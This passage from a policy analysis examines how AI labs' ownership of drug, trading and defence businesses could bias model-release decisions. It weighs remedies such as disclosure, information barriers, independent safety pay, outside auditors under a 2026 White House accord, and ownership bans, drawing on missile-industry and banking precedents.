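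The separation was incomplete. Space Technology Laboratories kept advising on existing missile programmes, including Minuteman, while banned from making parts for them. It could compete for other work, and TRW became one of the country's main satellite makers. The advice seems to have been good, since Minuteman entered service in 1962, only about four years after the Air Force approved it. The complaints were mostly about how the company could use its position, not about proven favouritism. Even so, competitors were reluctant to share their designs with a company they expected to bid against.

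Removing the profit motive also created problems. In 1965 another congressional inquiry criticised the Aerospace Corporation's salaries and spending. A non-profit adviser that gets nearly all its income from the Air Force has a reason to keep the Air Force happy, even though it has no equipment to sell. A non-profit AI tester that depended on Pentagon contracts would have the same incentive to please the Pentagon.

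### Conflict-of-interest rules today

The Pentagon issued general rules on these conflicts of interest in 1963, and they later became part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. Under the long-standing rule, a company that provides systems engineering and technical direction for a system, without overall responsibility for building it, generally can't supply the system or its main parts. A 2009 law required the Pentagon to apply a similar restriction to companies that advise on major weapons programmes and to those companies' affiliates.

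Courts and the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts, recognise three types of organisational conflict:

- **Biased ground rules.** A company helps to write the requirements for a contract that it or an affiliate could win. For example, a lab might help the Pentagon design a test for military AI on which its own model does well.
- **Impaired objectivity.** A company has to judge its own work or that of an affiliate or competitor. This could happen if officials used Grok to compare SpaceX's launch bid with a rival's.
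- **Unequal access to information.** A company learns something from government work that would help it win another contract. A lab might see a competitor's plans in the requests that officials send to its model.

Officials must look for significant conflicts of interest before awarding a contract, and then avoid, reduce or formally waive them. Limiting who sees information can help with unequal access but does little about impaired objectivity, because the company as a whole still gains from a favourable judgement.

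Congress ordered an update of the conflict-of-interest rules in 2022, after learning that the consultancy McKinsey had advised both opioid makers and the agency that regulates them. Regulators proposed new text in January 2025, but later that year the government began to rewrite the whole regulation. The wording has been unsettled since then, though the three types of conflict are based on decades of decisions.

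These rules have a large gap in their coverage of AI. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were "other transaction agreements", a flexible type of contract meant to attract companies that rarely work for the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation generally doesn't apply to these agreements, so officials have to write any protection against conflicts of interest into each one.

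Even with full coverage, the rules would mainly protect the government and competing bidders. They could stop a lab from evaluating its sister company's satellites, but they would not require the lab to publish its safety tests or delay a dangerous model.

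## Boards, information barriers and separation of businesses

Conflict-of-interest rules for federal contracts let a lab's managers and directors decide whether to release a dangerous model. Their decision may depend partly on whether they profit from the drug programme, trading desk or military contractor that wants to use it. OpenAI comes closest to giving people outside the business the power to stop a release. At Alphabet and SpaceX, the people with the final say own large stakes in all of the company's businesses.

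### Who can stop a release

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety executive decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing it. The trust elects a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but this gives it power over appointments rather than over the release of particular models.

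In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This helps protect directors who turn down a profitable release for safety reasons, but doesn't require them to do so.

The co-founders' controlling share carries no right to profits, but they own other shares, so a successful drug would make them richer. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Directors the trustees appoint can also have outside interests. Narasimhan, for example, runs Novartis, which develops drugs for muscle diseases, as Anthropic now does.

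The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation is a non-profit, and since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 it has appointed the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

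The foundation still gains from OpenAI's other businesses, because it received about 26% of the company in the restructuring. Its directors can't keep that money, but they can spend it on causes they care about, including a promised programme to cure diseases. At the time, all of them except the chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is little help in judging the committee, since OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly defended that decision. A release that management wanted and the committee opposed would be a better test.

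A board may also find its formal powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it, but he returned within five days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal led by Thrive Capital that valued the company at about $86 billion. The episode showed that directors without shares can lose to employees who have them, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

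Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They also profit from both Google and Isomorphic Labs. Internal councils review Google DeepMind's models, but their members work for the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic that year and ran it alongside DeepMind, so he was responsible for both DeepMind's models and Isomorphic's drugs.

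Control is most concentrated at SpaceX, where Musk holds about 82% of the votes and could replace directors who blocked a release. He also gains from all three businesses: the rockets, the satellites and the lab. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported that it had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Would a separate company refuse?

Other companies can also slow a lab down if it depends on them. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that this makes vertical integration dangerous. It describes a hypothetical industry in which five separate companies make the chips, produce the operating systems, collect the training data, train the models and adapt them for particular uses. Any of the five could decide that AI was becoming frightening and delay the others, whereas a single company that did everything would need nobody else's consent.

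Suppose each of the five companies has a 20% chance of refusing to go on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is then 67%, compared with 20% for a single company that does everything. But this depends on there being only one company at each stage, which is why AI Impacts also wants competitors to merge. With three competitors at each stage, all three would have to refuse, and the chance of that happening at any of the five stages is only about 4%. That is still better than the 0.8% chance that three fully integrated companies would all stop. Most stages have several suppliers, though a few have a dominant one, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips.

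The argument also concerns the inputs to AI development, whereas a drug company only uses the finished model. If the drug company stops buying the model, the lab loses some income but can keep training. Buying a drug company therefore removes a much weaker check on the lab than buying its chip supplier would.

Companies do sometimes refuse business on principle. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI. SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, could slow Anthropic down more seriously by withdrawing it. But SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year, and because it owns a competing lab, nobody could be sure that safety was the reason.

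There is a longer record of such refusals with execution drugs. In 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it after Italy, where it planned to make the drug, objected to its use in executions. Several states switched to another sedative, pentobarbital, but within months its Danish maker, Lundbeck, restricted prisons' access to it. States then turned to pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and to other methods. Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, partly for unrelated legal reasons, but were above 40 again in 2025. The refusals delayed executions for years but did not stop them. These companies gave up very little income by refusing, and a company whose main customer is an AI lab would find it much harder to refuse.

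The main reply to AI Impacts is that a common owner bears more of the consequences. Suppose extra testing costs a lab $300 million in delayed sales but cuts expected losses from faults by $200 million at the lab and $150 million at a drug company that relies on its model. A separate lab counts only its own $200 million and releases the model at once, while an owner of both counts $350 million and waits, unless the delay also costs the drug company more than $50 million. The drug company could pay a separate lab to wait, but it may not know the model has a fault.

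This reply works best for ordinary faults that hurt customers. AI Impacts worries about catastrophes, which mostly harm people who own neither company, so a common owner has no more reason than a separate lab to take those losses into account.

### Disclosure, barriers and independent pay

Several remedies would leave the businesses in one company but try to keep their profits from influencing the release decision. Others would split the company up. The table lists the remedies from weakest to strongest and shows how each affects the three channels through which ownership changes a lab's incentives.

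| Remedy | Shared delay | Shared harm | Private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published conflicts | Unchanged, but visible | Unchanged, but visible | Unchanged, but visible |
| Information barriers | Weaker if the people who decide don't know what the business would lose | Weaker for the same reason | Weaker if the business can't learn about unreleased models |
| Safety team with separate pay and reporting line | Weaker within the team | Weaker within the team | Unchanged, unless the team also approves in-house use |
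| Equal access for outside firms | Unchanged | Unchanged | Mostly removed |
| Outside auditors | Unchanged, but harder to act on | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless they also check in-house use |
| Separate company | Weaker as the owner sells shares | Weaker as the owner sells shares | Weaker if the model goes to others too |
| Ban on ownership | Removed | Removed | Removed, unless a contract restores it |

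Shared harm is the channel that encourages caution, so a remedy that weakens it also weakens the lab's incentive to be careful. The strongest remedies remove all three channels, including this one.

A lab could publish which of its businesses would gain from releasing a model and which were already using it. Readers could then discount its safety claims, but they might not discount them enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that interest, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not fully correct for this. The advisers may have felt that disclosure entitled them to exaggerate.

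An information barrier could stop a trading desk from learning a model's release date, or stop the people who decide on the release from learning how much the desk would lose from a delay. Information still gets through such barriers. Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman's *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates* (2008) found that mutual funds owned by banks bought more shares in companies that had just borrowed from those banks, and did well on these purchases. The effect seemed to depend on whether staff knew each other and how close their offices were, which suggests that they passed information on informally. Senior executives also need information from both sides of a barrier to run the company, and they usually have the final say on a release.

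An information barrier doesn't remove the profit motive, even when it works. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, let Coca-Cola and PepsiCo buy large bottling companies that also bottled drinks for a competitor, Dr Pepper Snapple. It required them to keep the competitor's confidential plans from their own marketing staff. Fernando Luco and Guillermo Marshall found in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (2020) that the integrated bottlers then raised the prices of Dr Pepper Snapple drinks by a little over 1%, while the prices of Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's own drinks fell by about as much. The bottlers didn't need confidential information to do this, because they earned more whenever a customer chose their owner's brand.

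Pay could change that motive for the people who judge safety. Lab employees often receive much of their pay in shares, whose value includes every downstream business. A lab could instead pay its safety team in cash and have it report to independent directors. Research on banks gives this idea some support. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength of their risk departments, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and took less extreme risks during it. But cautious banks may choose strong risk departments, so pay may not explain the difference. The 2003 settlement on stock research, which separated analysts' pay from their banks' other business, is better evidence that such rules can reduce bias.

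A well-paid and independent team still fails if executives ignore it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face. The team therefore needs the authority to stop a release, or at least direct access to directors who can.

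### Equal access and the missile mergers

Equal access means outside firms get a model on the same date and terms as the lab's own businesses. This deals directly with foreclosure, but it can make a lab less careful. In the worked example, the lab delays release until it finishes testing only because its trading desk earns money from the model in the meantime. Without that head start, the lab releases the model before the tests are finished. The lab could give outside firms early access as well, but then many more people would be using a model it had not fully tested.

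American regulators have tried both barriers and equal access in the missile industry. In 2018 the FTC allowed Northrop Grumman to buy Orbital ATK for about $7.8 billion. Orbital ATK made solid rocket motors, which power most missiles, and Aerojet Rocketdyne was its only large American competitor. Northrop's rivals needed those motors to build their own missiles. As a condition of the purchase, Northrop had to supply its competitors without discrimination and keep their confidential information away from its missile teams. The Pentagon would choose a compliance officer to monitor both requirements.

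The terms were soon tested when Northrop and Boeing became the last two contenders to build a replacement for the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing withdrew in July 2019, complaining that the motor business gave Northrop an unfair advantage on price and that Northrop had been slow to agree on protection for Boeing's information. Northrop, the only bidder, won the contract of about $13.3 billion in 2020. The FTC opened an investigation into whether Northrop had kept to the terms. Boeing's complaint does not prove that Northrop broke them, since Boeing could also buy motors from Aerojet and may have expected to lose anyway. But equal access did not give Boeing enough confidence to bid, so the government lost the competition that the terms were meant to protect.

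Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Aerojet for $4.4 billion in December 2020 and made similar promises. This time the FTC sued to block the purchase, partly because it doubted that such promises would work, and Lockheed abandoned the deal in February 2022. The FTC's new leaders were more sceptical of mergers generally, so its change of mind was not purely a response to Northrop. In 2023 L3Harris bought Aerojet. L3Harris was a defence company, but it did not compete with Aerojet's main customers to build complete missiles.

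Broader studies disagree about how well these terms work. *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) judged the remedies successful in all four of the vertical mergers it studied closely, but that is a small sample and the FTC was reviewing its own cases. John Kwoka's *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015) gathered research on many mergers and found that prices tended to rise more when regulators relied on rules of conduct than when they made companies sell businesses. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, criticised his methods and the small number of cases behind that comparison.

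An AI lab's compliance would probably be harder to check than Northrop's. A missile maker knows whether its motors have arrived, but a drug company may not notice that its requests run more slowly or that the lab's own scientists have a newer version of the model. An inspector would need records of which model version each team used and when.

### Auditors and the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by President Trump and six companies, has four parts (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment, and an independent committee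 of the board is to oversee the whole arrangement.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The agreement is voluntary, and Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

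The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) do not mention subsidiaries or sister companies. The monitoring is supposed to cover a company's models "during training and deployment", so it could include a model that a drug subsidiary uses if in-house use counts as deployment. Those passages would not stop the company from considering the subsidiary's profits when it makes release decisions, or require the internal team's pay to be independent of those profits.

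It also matters which company in a group makes the commitment. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI among the signatories, but by December the White House was naming SpaceX. If SpaceX is responsible, the board committee will consist of directors who also oversee the rocket business and whom Musk can replace. Alphabet owns all of Google, so Google's committee would presumably consist of Alphabet directors, who also oversee Isomorphic. These directors could see conflicts between the businesses more easily than a lab's own board could, but they would also have a duty to the shareholders who profit from all the businesses.

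Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes them independent. Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a lab's safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. The problem is real, although Desai would gain from rules that favour established auditors. At a lab with a drug programme, an auditor could examine the public model thoroughly and never look at the version the lab's own scientists use.

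How an auditor is chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully it reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment they ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Checks arranged by the researchers found that 59% did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In that group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

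Under the accord, each lab hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories normally did. A central fund could pay AI auditors instead, but their judgements about catastrophic risk would be harder to recheck than smoke readings, because such judgements may have no right answer. Auditors also wouldn't change a lab's incentives, since a lab that stood to lose $1.2 billion by waiting would still lose it. They would, however, make it harder for the lab to justify an early release with a conveniently low estimate of the risk.

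### Separate companies and bans

Making a business a separate company does little if the same owner keeps all the shares. Competitors kept complaining about TRW's missile advisers after the advisers got their own board. Limited liability can even make an owner less careful.

Selling shares to outsiders changes the incentives more. In the worked example, an eight-week delay costs the owner of a software subsidiary $1.2 billion. Selling 40% of the subsidiary cuts that to $1.04 billion, and selling all of it cuts it to $800 million. But the lab in that example releases the model early even without the subsidiary. Separation can change the decision only when a lab would have delayed the release if it didn't own the business.

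A ban on ownership is the strictest option, but a lab could get round it with a contract. Suppose a lab has to sell its drug programme, then gives the buyer exclusive early use of each new model in return for half of the profits. The lab no longer owns the programme, but it still has a reason to keep the model from other drug companies. A useful ban would have to cover profit-sharing and exclusive access as well as shares. It would have to apply to sister companies, an issue that also arises with the Volcker rule on bank trading. It would still have to allow ordinary royalties, or labs could hardly work with drug companies.

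### The case against separation

Labs say they learn from running these businesses, and a ban on owning them would prevent some of that learning. A lab could learn many of the same things through a research contract with an independent drug company, but the drug company would probably share fewer of its failures.

A ban might also make patients wait longer for treatments. Suppose a new medicine would save 5,000 lives a year, and a lab that owned the programme could finish it a year sooner than anyone else. A ban would then lead to 5,000 more deaths. If a drug company renting the same model could finish only a month later than the lab, the ban would lead to about 400. There is no evidence yet for either figure, because no frontier lab or sister company has brought a medicine to approval. The harm is likely to be greatest for rare diseases, where few other companies would take over a programme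 like Mithril's.

Earlier bans on vertical integration have sometimes hurt customers. Several American states stopped oil refiners from running their own petrol stations, partly to protect independent dealers. Michael Vita estimated in *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control* (2000) that these laws raised petrol prices by two to three cents a gallon. The study shows that separation can raise prices, but not whether it would be worthwhile for AI labs, because petrol stations have no influence over decisions to release dangerous models.

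A ban could also help companies it does not cover. An American law would not apply to DeepSeek or High-Flyer. If it covered only new purchases, Alphabet and SpaceX would keep the kinds of businesses that OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer buy. A lab without other income might then depend more on its next launch, which could make it less willing to delay it.

The weight this objection deserves depends on the size of the businesses. Coefficient Bio cost Anthropic about two days' revenue, so losing it would hardly put Anthropic behind its rivals, but owning it probably doesn't distort release decisions much either. At that size, publishing conflicts of interest and giving the safety team independent pay would be easy precautions. The case for separation is stronger for a large trading business, because a trader can profit from an unreleased model immediately, much of that profit comes at other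 investors' expense, and no patients depend on the result.
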